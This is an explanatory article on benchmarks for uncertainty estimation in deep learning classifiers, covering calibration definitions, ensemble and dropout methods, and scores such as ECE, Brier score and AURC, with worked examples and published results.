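# Benchmarks for testing uncertainty estimation in deep learning

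## What is being tested when a model's uncertainty is tested?

A benchmark for uncertainty estimation is a standard task for checking whether the confidence that a deep learning model attaches to its answers can be trusted. Most of these benchmarks involve classification, in which the model receives an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and outputs one label from a fixed list with a probability. An uncertainty benchmark counts the correct labels, as an ordinary benchmark does, but also examines the probabilities, because people and machines act on them. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car whose detection network cannot confidently predict whether something is in the road. The car should then rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake, which only works if the network's output reflects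 this uncertainty.

### From a photograph to a confidence

Take a network that sorts photographs into three classes: cat, dog and horse. A photograph goes in as a grid of pixel values, passes through the network's layers, and comes out as three raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits. Suppose they are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. Logits can be any numbers, including negative ones, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

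$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. The example gives 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 4% for horse (the missing 1% is due to rounding). The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, cat, and its confidence is that probability, 84%.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for cat is 2 higher than the logit for dog, cat is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable, and adding 100 to every logit would not change the probabilities. They also sum to 1 whatever the photograph shows. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. Softmax cannot assign probability to "neither", so it divides all of it between cat and dog, and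 the split need not be even.

### Calibration

Nothing in the formula guarantees that an answer given at 84% has an 84% chance of being right, either. Calibration is the property that would make this true. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $\hat{P}$ for its confidence and $Y$ for the correct label. Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

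A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Out of 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. The definition applies to a long run of answers, so one wrong answer at 80% confidence is no evidence of a fault, but 50 wrong answers out of 100 are strong evidence. Researchers can't check the definition exactly on a finite test set, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two photographs receive the same value. Instead, they pool answers with similar confidence and compare the average confidence with the fraction that are correct.

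The definition covers only the top answer and ignores how the model spreads the rest of its probability. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two classifiers that process the same street image and both give 90% to "no creature". One puts the remaining 10% on "person" and the other on "animal". Every test of top-answer confidence scores these outputs identically, but an autonomous vehicle might need to behave quite differently in the two cases.

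The stricter requirement is that the whole probability vector be calibrated. Among all inputs that receive the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the three classes should occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists joint, full, canonical and strong calibration as names for this requirement, and places class-wise calibration between it and the weaker one. Class-wise calibration checks each class separately, so among all photographs to which the model assigns a 30% probability of "dog", 30% should show a dog.

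Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed a small example in which a model meets both of the weaker requirements and fails the strict one. The model makes six different predictions, all equally often:

| Predicted probabilities | Actual class frequencies | How often the top answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 |
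| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 |

Confidence is 0.6 in every row, and the right-hand column averages 0.6, so the top answer is calibrated. The errors also cancel within each class. For instance, when the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.1, the actual frequency is 0.2 in one row and 0 in the other, which average to 0.1. Yet none of the six predictions matches the frequencies beside it.

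*Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) reports a related gap in a real image classifier. After a standard correction, the classifier was nearly calibrated for its top answer but still far from calibrated class by class. Most benchmarks measure calibration only for the top answer, and "calibration" on its own usually means that. This is largely because, with many classes, a test set has far too few examples of any particular probability vector to estimate how often each class is correct when the model outputs that vector.

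### Ranking answers and noticing unfamiliar inputs

A calibrated model can still be useless. If 80% of the photographs in a collection show cats, a model that outputs "cat, 80%" every time is perfectly calibrated, even though its output doesn't depend on the photograph. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out that a model which returns the overall class frequencies for every input is calibrated even in the strict sense. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove more generally that a model is calibrated if it groups inputs by any feature, such as brightness, and returns the class frequencies within each group.

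The "cat, 80%" model's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A benchmark can therefore test whether a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Selective prediction depends on this ranking, because the model declines to answer below some confidence threshold and passes the case to a person. Ranking doesn't require calibration. For example, a model that is wrong half the time but gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one ranks them perfectly, even though its confidence is far too high.

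Benchmarks can also test whether confidence falls on inputs unlike the training data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) treats this as a separate goal from calibration. Some of these inputs still have a correct label, such as a blurred photograph of a cat, so a benchmark can check whether confidence drops as much as accuracy does. Others, such as a bird shown to a cat-and-dog network, have no correct label among the options. Every answer is then wrong, so strictly speaking the right confidence would be zero, but with two classes softmax cannot give its top answer less than 50%. Benchmarks therefore test only whether confidence is lower on such out-of-distribution inputs than on familiar ones.

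### Two sources of uncertainty

A model's low confidence can have different causes. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, use the example of grading tumours from microscope images. Even experienced pathologists disagree about the grade for some images, and training a model on a million more images would not remove that ambiguity. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data. But annotated pathology images are expensive, so a model may also be unsure because it has learned from too few of them. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more training data could reduce.

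The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. Widmann and colleagues mention that an additional staining of the tissue may reveal a grade that the image does not. A different measurement could therefore remove uncertainty that no number of similar images would. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe the split as a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the kind of model and the features it receives.

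If a network gives cat and dog 50% each, the photograph may be ambiguous or the network may have learned too little, and the probability alone doesn't show which. Comparing several networks can help. If they all give 50%, the photograph is probably ambiguous. If half of them give cat nearly 100% and the other half give dog nearly 100%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not settle the answer.

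### The methods that benchmarks compare

The simplest way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to use its softmax probability unchanged. This requires no extra computation and is the baseline other methods have to beat. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) object to reading this probability as the model's confidence, because a network extrapolates beyond the region of its training data, and far from that region the gap between logits can grow until softmax outputs a probability close to 1.

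Temperature scaling leaves the trained network alone and divides all its logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and confidence in "cat" drops from 84% to 63%; with $T = 0.5$, it rises to 98%. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the answer and the accuracy stay the same. Guo and colleagues choose $T$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood (a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability) on labelled data the network did not train on.

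The other methods in common use average the predictions of many networks, or of many versions of one network:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

The methods differ in where their $M$ predictions come from. A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed, consists of separately trained networks, five by default. Each network trains on the whole training set, but with different random initial weights and a different order of examples. This is enough to make their predictions differ on hard inputs, though training takes $M$ times as much computation as training one network.

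Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani keep it on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times, and average the results. In one demonstration, they gradually rotated a handwritten 1 and ran each image through the network 100 times. The network's answer changed from 1 to 5 to 7, and for the images labelled 5, the outputs varied so widely between passes that a high softmax value meant very little.

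A variational Bayesian network replaces each weight, normally a single number, with a probability distribution. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015), each weight has a learned mean and spread, which doubles the number of parameters. To make a prediction, the method draws several sets of weights from these distributions and averages the outputs. This approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation, which averages over all possible settings of the weights according to their probability given the training data and is intractable for any network of practical size.

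According to Gillis and Trappenberg, methods that average several predictions differ importantly in how varied those predictions are. Separately trained networks tend to reach quite different solutions to the same task. Dropout and the usual variational approximations sample around one solution, so their predictions are more alike and may understate epistemic uncertainty.

### What makes up a benchmark

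To compare such methods fairly, a benchmark fixes the data and the scores. In a typical split, Guo and colleagues divide CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, into 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing. The tuning images must be separate from both other sets. Large networks classify nearly all their training images correctly, so very high confidence would look justified if the temperature were chosen on those images. Choosing it on the test images would fit it to the same labels used to score it.

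The clean test set comes from the same source as the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) add two kinds of unfamiliar data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, whose design many later benchmarks resemble. They distort the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity, which gives 80 shifted conditions with known labels. They also show networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

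A benchmark also needs a rule about what a method may learn in advance. Some techniques for detecting out-of-distribution inputs train on examples of them or add a "none of the above" class. Ovadia and colleagues left these techniques out because it is hard to compare them fairly with methods that do neither.

The last part of a benchmark is a set of scores, and no single score covers everything. Where labels exist, researchers can measure the gap between confidence and accuracy, or score the full set of probabilities against the correct label. None of the model's classes is correct for the house numbers, so researchers can only compare its confidence on them with its confidence on familiar images. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend reporting several scores and, where possible, giving each method the same amount of computation. Ovadia and colleagues' ensembles, for example, contained ten networks,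 which take much more training than a single network with a fitted temperature.

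## How is the quality of a model's confidence scored?

Researchers score a model's confidence in several ways, and different scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) illustrates this with two imaginary models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, so an investor can't use its confidence to tell which answers are wrong. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who acted only on B's answers at 0.6 would never act on a wrong prediction.

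### Proper scoring rules

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability $p_i(y_i)$ that the model gave to the correct label $y_i$ of each test case, and averages over the $n$ cases:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

Lower scores are better. The network from the previous section, which gave a photograph 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 4% for horse, scores 0.17 if the photograph shows a cat and 3.17 if it shows a horse. The score has no upper limit. A network that gives the correct label a probability of one in a million scores 13.8, as much as about 80 such cat photographs combined, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the average.

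The Brier score uses squared differences and covers every class. With $o_{ik}$ equal to 1 for the correct label and 0 for all others, it is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(p_i(k) - o_{ik}\right)^2$$

The same photograph gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it shows a cat and 1.64 if it shows a horse. The score for a single case can't exceed 2, so the Brier score penalizes rare, severe errors less than NLL does.

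Both scores also have a simpler version that treats "the answer is right" as the event and the confidence as its forecast probability. The Brier score on correctness is the average of $(\hat{p}_i - c_i)^2$, where $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence and $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the two stock models:

$$\text{A: } 0.95 \times 0.05^2 + 0.05 \times 0.95^2 = 0.0475 \qquad \text{B: } 0.4 \times 0.4^2 + 0.6 \times 0.4^2 = 0.16$$

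NLL on correctness also favours A, with a score of 0.20 against 0.51. A still scores better when all three classes are counted. Galil and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.096 and 0.54, which match the values obtained if each model splits its remaining probability evenly between the other two classes.

These scores are proper, which means that a forecaster can't expect to gain by reporting anything other than the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$, the expected penalty is

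$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. Some reasonable-looking penalties don't have this property. With the absolute difference in place of the square, an answer with an 80% chance of being right costs 0.32 on average if the model reports 80%, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. A model could improve its score by exaggerating.

The same algebra splits the Brier score into parts. Group the answers by confidence, so that group $k$ contains $n_k$ answers with confidence $p_k$, of which a fraction $a_k$ are right, and let $a$ be the overall accuracy. Then

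$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution is a credit for sorting answers into groups whose accuracies differ. The uncertainty term depends only on the model's accuracy, not on its confidence, because the event being predicted is that the model is right. In a rain forecast, the same term depends only on how often it rains.

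Model A's score splits into 0 − 0 + 0.0475, and Model B's into 0.16 − 0.24 + 0.24. B's resolution is as high as it can be, and its entire score comes from miscalibration. Replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 would reduce B's score to zero. No similar change can improve A's score, because A gives every answer the same confidence, 0.95, which doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the split from the Brier score to all strictly proper scores (those that only the true probabilities minimise) and to any finite number of classes. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that recalibration, which passes a finished model's outputs through a correcting function, can remove only the miscalibration part, so researchers can also compare recalibration methods by how far they lower a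 proper score. The drawback of proper scores is that the total combines miscalibration with the other parts of the split. For example, A beat B on both scores largely because A is right more often.

### Calibration error and reliability diagrams

Expected calibration error (ECE) tries to isolate miscalibration. It sorts the answers by confidence into $M$ bins, most often 15 bins of equal width between 0 and 1. Within each bin $B_m$ it compares the fraction of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and it averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each bin:

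$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so its ECE is 0. B's answers fall into two bins, one with confidence 0.6 where every answer is right and one with confidence 0.4 where every answer is wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.4 in both bins, so B's ECE is 0.4. Because ECE takes absolute values, it doesn't show that B is underconfident in one bin and overconfident in the other.

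Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, which for B is also 0.40. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. Its weakness is that the worst bin may hold very few answers. For example, a bin with a single answer at confidence 0.5 has a gap of 0.5 whether that answer is right or wrong.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's bars follow the diagonal, and an overconfident model's bars fall below it. The diagram shows at which confidence levels the model is miscalibrated and in which direction, but not how many answers each bin contains, so Guo and colleagues plot a histogram of the confidences alongside it.

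ECE is easy to game. Suppose B's developer replaces the confidence on every answer with 0.4, B's overall accuracy. The ECE falls from 0.40 to 0, but the investor can no longer use the confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score on correctness, which is a proper score, worsens from 0.16 to 0.24.

### Scores for ranking and for declining to answer

To test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, benchmarks use AUROC. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

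$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}(\hat{p}_{\text{right}} > \hat{p}_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}(\hat{p}_{\text{right}} = \hat{p}_{\text{wrong}})$$

Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, because every pair is a tie. Model B scores a perfect 1.0. Galil and colleagues measured 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found values between 0.77 and 0.88. In psychological studies, people judging their own answers tend to score between 0.6 and 0.75, though Galil and colleagues call the comparison somewhat unfair.

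AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a recalibration that preserves the order can't change it. Temperature scaling can change the order when there are three or more classes. For example, an input with logits 2, 1 and −10 gets a confidence of 73%, and one with logits 2, 0.2 and 0.2 gets 75%. At a temperature of 2, these become 62% and 55%, which reverses their order. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC as well as calibration.

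A perfect AUROC still doesn't show how many questions a model can safely answer. The risk-coverage curve does. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, let the model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Coverage is the share of cases it then answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

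$$\text{coverage}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{p}_i > \theta] \qquad \text{risk}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{p}_i > \theta]\,(1 - c_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{p}_i > \theta]}$$

The curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. One network, tested on 10,000 images from the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, had an error rate of 29% when it classified every image and about 6% when it classified only the half it was most confident about.

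The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) condenses this into one number, the average risk over all levels of coverage. Lower is better. A's risk is 0.05 everywhere, so its AURC is 0.05. B makes no mistakes up to a coverage of 0.4. Beyond that point it has only wrong answers left to add, and if ties are broken at random its risk at coverage $c$ is $(c - 0.4)/c$:

$$\text{AURC}_B = \int_{0.4}^{1} \frac{c - 0.4}{c}\,dc = 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.23$$

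Galil and colleagues print 0.12 for B, which doesn't match this formula, but A scores better with either value. The lowest AURC any ranking could achieve at B's accuracy is 0.23. Geifman and colleagues derive this minimum for any error rate $r$ as approximately $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$. B reaches it, so its poor AURC is entirely due to its low accuracy.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem et al., 2024) shows that AURC is equivalent to a weighted error rate. If a share $u$ of all answers have at least as much confidence as a given mistake, that mistake counts towards the risk at every coverage from $u$ to 1, which gives it a weight of $-\ln u$. A mistake at the top 1% mark for confidence has a weight of 4.6, one in the middle has 0.7, and one at the bottom has almost none.

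Geifman and colleagues tried to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the lowest AURC possible at the model's accuracy. This excess AURC is 0 for B and 0.049 for A, which reverses their order. But it still depends on accuracy. Galil and colleagues compare two models that give the same confidence to every answer, one with 20% accuracy and one with 80%. Neither model's confidence ranks its answers, yet their excess AURCs are about 0.32 and 0.18.

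When a user knows what accuracy a task requires, the most direct score is the largest coverage at which the model reaches that accuracy. At a required accuracy of 99%, A can answer no cases and B can answer 40% of them. If the requirement drops to 90%, A can answer every case, while B can still answer only 40%. Galil and colleagues found a real example on ImageNet. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it could not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage, whereas ViT-B/32-SAM did so at every coverage below 50%.

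| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.40 | A |
| NLL on correctness | 0.20 | 0.51 | A |
| Brier score on correctness | 0.0475 | 0.16 | A |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | A |
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 | A |
| Excess AURC | 0.049 | 0 | B |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.5 | 1.0 | B |
| Coverage at 99% accuracy | 0 | 0.40 | B |

Galil and colleagues argue that the choice of score should depend on the task, including whether the model is allowed to decline to answer. They consider ECE or the Brier score more useful than AUROC for weather forecasting, for example, because a forecaster has to publish a probability every day.

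### Why calibration error is hard to estimate

The figures for A and B are exact because the example fixes how often each model is right at each confidence. On a real test set, researchers can only estimate these accuracies by grouping predictions into bins, so the calibration error they compute can be too low or too high. NLL and the Brier score don't require this estimate because they use only the probabilities and labels of the individual cases.

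Expected calibration error (ECE) is too low when errors within a bin cancel. Suppose a bin runs from 0.8 to 0.9 and holds 100 answers at 0.81, of which 90 are right, and 100 answers at 0.89, of which 80 are right. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, although every confidence in it is off by 0.09. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it, and that for any choice of bins there are cases where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

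Using too few bins can make a model's calibration error look smaller than it is. In one experiment, an ImageNet classifier with 64.3% accuracy was recalibrated with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from the model's scores to probabilities. On 25,000 held-out images, the calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. The experiment used squared gaps, but the same pattern was reported for ordinary ECE. Published errors for methods of this kind, including temperature scaling, were therefore probably too low.

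Using more bins causes a different problem, because each bin then holds fewer answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 answers at 80% confidence, often 18 or 22 will be right instead of 20. The average gap from chance alone is about 0.06, and because ECE takes absolute values, gaps in different bins never cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with realistic confidences a million times, with 200 answers each time. ECE consistently indicated substantial miscalibration. This upward bias is worst for the best-calibrated models, which are the ones recalibration methods are designed to produce.

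The best number of bins balances the two problems and depends on the size of the test set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) show in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* that, under mild smoothness assumptions, this number grows with the cube root of the number of test cases. Their bound on the bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

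ECE also depends on where the bins lie. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that networks give most of their answers at very high confidence, so with equal-width bins, one or two bins usually determine nearly the whole ECE. They also object that ECE ignores every probability except the highest one. They propose alternatives, including measures that compute the error separately for each class and bins that hold equal numbers of predictions.

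These choices can change which method scores best. Nixon and colleagues tested two versions of histogram binning on ImageNet, and each did best on the measure that resembled it. Histogram binning is a recalibration method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data. The ordinary version reduced ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, while a version that worked class by class raised it to 0.083. When they computed ECE class by class instead, the class-by-class version had the lowest error at 0.156, compared with 0.181 for the ordinary version and 0.224 for the uncalibrated model.

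Roelofs and colleagues tested how well ECE works for choosing among three recalibration methods. They estimated the true calibration error of ten networks by fitting smooth curves to the networks' outputs. Choosing by ECE gave the same method as choosing by this estimate for three of the ten networks. The researchers also estimated that detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points takes more than 10,000 test cases, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points can be detected reliably.

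*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is less critical of ECE. It compared calibration measures across 117,702 trained networks and found that ECE ranked them much as most other measures did. The exception was the class-by-class error with equally filled bins, a combination close to what Nixon and colleagues recommend. On a reduced version of ImageNet, this class-by-class measure tended to rank networks in the opposite order to the others, and Tao and colleagues conclude that it may be unreliable. With many classes, most class probabilities are close to zero, and these values fill most of the bins. Nixon and colleagues had noticed the same problem and suggested leaving out probabilities below a cutoff such as 0.01. The disagreement about ECE is probably smaller than it looks, because ECE may be good enough to rank networks of very different quality, as Tao and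 colleagues did, but not to compare recalibration methods whose errors differ by a percentage point or two.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) defends expected calibration error (ECE) against the theoretical objection that a tiny change in a model's confidence can make the error jump. For example, if a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, its calibration error is 0. Changing its confidence to 0.501 on right answers and 0.499 on wrong ones raises the true calibration error to about 0.5. The paper argues that real networks don't run into such jumps because their data and training are noisy. This answers the objection, but small test sets and badly placed bins remain a problem.

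### Better estimates and guaranteed bounds

The simplest remedy is to give every bin the same number of answers. Roelofs and colleagues found that this reduced the bias of every binned estimator they tried. They also proposed choosing the number of bins by starting with two and adding more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. A dip suggests that the bins are now small enough to pick up noise. The resulting estimator chose the right recalibration method for seven of the ten networks, compared with three for ordinary ECE.

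Another remedy, which Kumar and colleagues borrowed from weather forecasting, is to subtract the amount that chance is expected to add to each bin's squared gap. For the 25 answers at 80%, that amount is roughly 0.8 × 0.2 / 25 = 0.0064. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, this correction was less biased than their own method for perfectly calibrated models, but more biased for realistic ones.

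*Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) found every estimator of calibration error too inaccurate on small samples and advises against measuring calibration on such samples. Above 300 cases, many of the estimators performed about equally well.

Calibration error is the part of a score that recalibration can remove, so it can also be estimated without bins. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a recalibration function on four fifths of the test data, measure how much it improves the score on the remaining fifth, and repeat this for each fifth. If the model is calibrated, recalibration has no error to remove. A poorly fitted function misses some of the possible improvement, so on average the estimate is never above the true error. The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

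V-ECE was tested on problems with a known calibration error, built from the outputs of 344 real classifiers for tabular data. With more than two classes, it was the most accurate of five estimators, though it typically recovered only about 72% of the true error. With two classes its advantage was smaller, and for the ordinary absolute gap, the difference between V-ECE and plain ECE with 15 equally filled bins was not statistically significant.

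Certifying that a model is well calibrated requires an upper bound on its calibration error, not an estimate that tends to be too low. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) provides such a bound for models with two classes. No bound is possible without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence, because accuracy could jump up and down between any two observed confidence values. One of the paper's two methods assumes a limit on the sum of all these rises and falls. For instance, if accuracy never falls as confidence rises, the sum can't exceed 1.

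Their preferred method ensures that the assumption holds by adding a small random amount to each probability the model outputs, which blurs any sharp jumps. In three tasks, including film reviews and spam detection, random changes on a scale of about 0.016 had almost no effect on AUROC for separating the two classes.

Ciosek and colleagues also compared their bounds with ordinary ECE on four artificial problems where they knew the true error. ECE was very competitive on three, but on the fourth it was far off, and more data didn't help. The guaranteed bounds kept tightening with more data, but slowly. Estimating the calibration error to within about 0.01 takes roughly ten million labelled examples, a thousand times as many as the CIFAR-10 test set contains.

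## Why does high accuracy not show that a model's confidence can be trusted?

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score. Confidence also depends on how far that score lies above the others, so two networks can give the same answer to every test case and still report very different confidences. Temperature scaling makes this easy to see, because it changes the confidence and never the answer. For an input with logits 2, 1 and 0:

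| Temperature | Logits after division | Probabilities | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | first class |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | first class |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | first class |

Lowering the softmax temperature pushes a model's confidence towards 100%. Raising it pushes the confidence towards an even split between the classes, which is 33% with three classes and 0.1% with 1,000. The model's confidence can be anywhere between these limits while its answers, and therefore its accuracy, stay the same.

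An accurate model can still lose its users money if it overstates its confidence. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time but always reports 99% confidence. A user who believes the 99% expects 10 errors in 1,000 cases, but the model makes 100. If checking an answer by hand costs $1 and an uncaught error costs $50, the user will skip the checks, expecting to lose 50 cents per case, but will actually lose $5 per case on average. If the model had reported 90%, the user would have checked every answer.

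### The accurate networks of 2017 were overconfident

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on tasks with two classes. Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues tested much larger networks and found that most of them were not. Their image datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, house numbers from Google Street View, 200 species of birds and 196 kinds of cars. For text, they used two collections of news articles sorted by topic and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment, once with two labels and once with five. ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. Some of their results, before and after temperature scaling:

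| Dataset | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| House numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 1.98% | 0.44% | 0.17% |
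| SST, two labels | TreeLSTM | 11.81% | 6.63% | 1.84% |
| Reuters news | averaging network, 3 layers | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% |

On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a small design from 1998, classifies 55% of the test images correctly and the 110-layer ResNet classifies 72% correctly, but the ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) is more than three times as large. LeNet's average confidence closely matches its accuracy, while the ResNet's average confidence is far above its own accuracy. If the ResNet is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE of 16.53% means its average confidence is about 89%.

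The ResNet's overconfidence also hid most of its advantage over LeNet on negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better. The ResNet scored 1.50 and LeNet 1.66 before temperature scaling, and 1.04 and 1.66 after it. Temperature scaling does not change accuracy, so a benchmark that reported only accuracy would not have shown the ResNet's improvement.

Some of the small values in the last column are close to the smallest the test sets can measure. SST has only 1,821 test reviews for the two-label task, so much of the remaining 1.84% may be chance, though the drop from 6.63% is too large to be chance. The slight increase on Reuters, which has 2,189 test articles, is probably chance.

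Calibration can also improve while accuracy falls sharply. Guo and colleagues applied histogram binning to the ImageNet ResNet, adjusting the probabilities class by class. This reduced its ECE from 5.48% to 4.36%, but changed so many of the network's answers that the error rate rose from 22% to 48%.

### How training drives confidence up

Guo and colleagues then varied one feature of a network at a time. Calibration error grew as they added layers to a ResNet or made its layers wider. It also grew when they added batch normalization, which stabilizes training by rescaling the values inside a network, even though accuracy improved slightly. Calibration improved as they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept improving well past the point where accuracy was best. They proposed a mechanism but did not claim that these features cause miscalibration.

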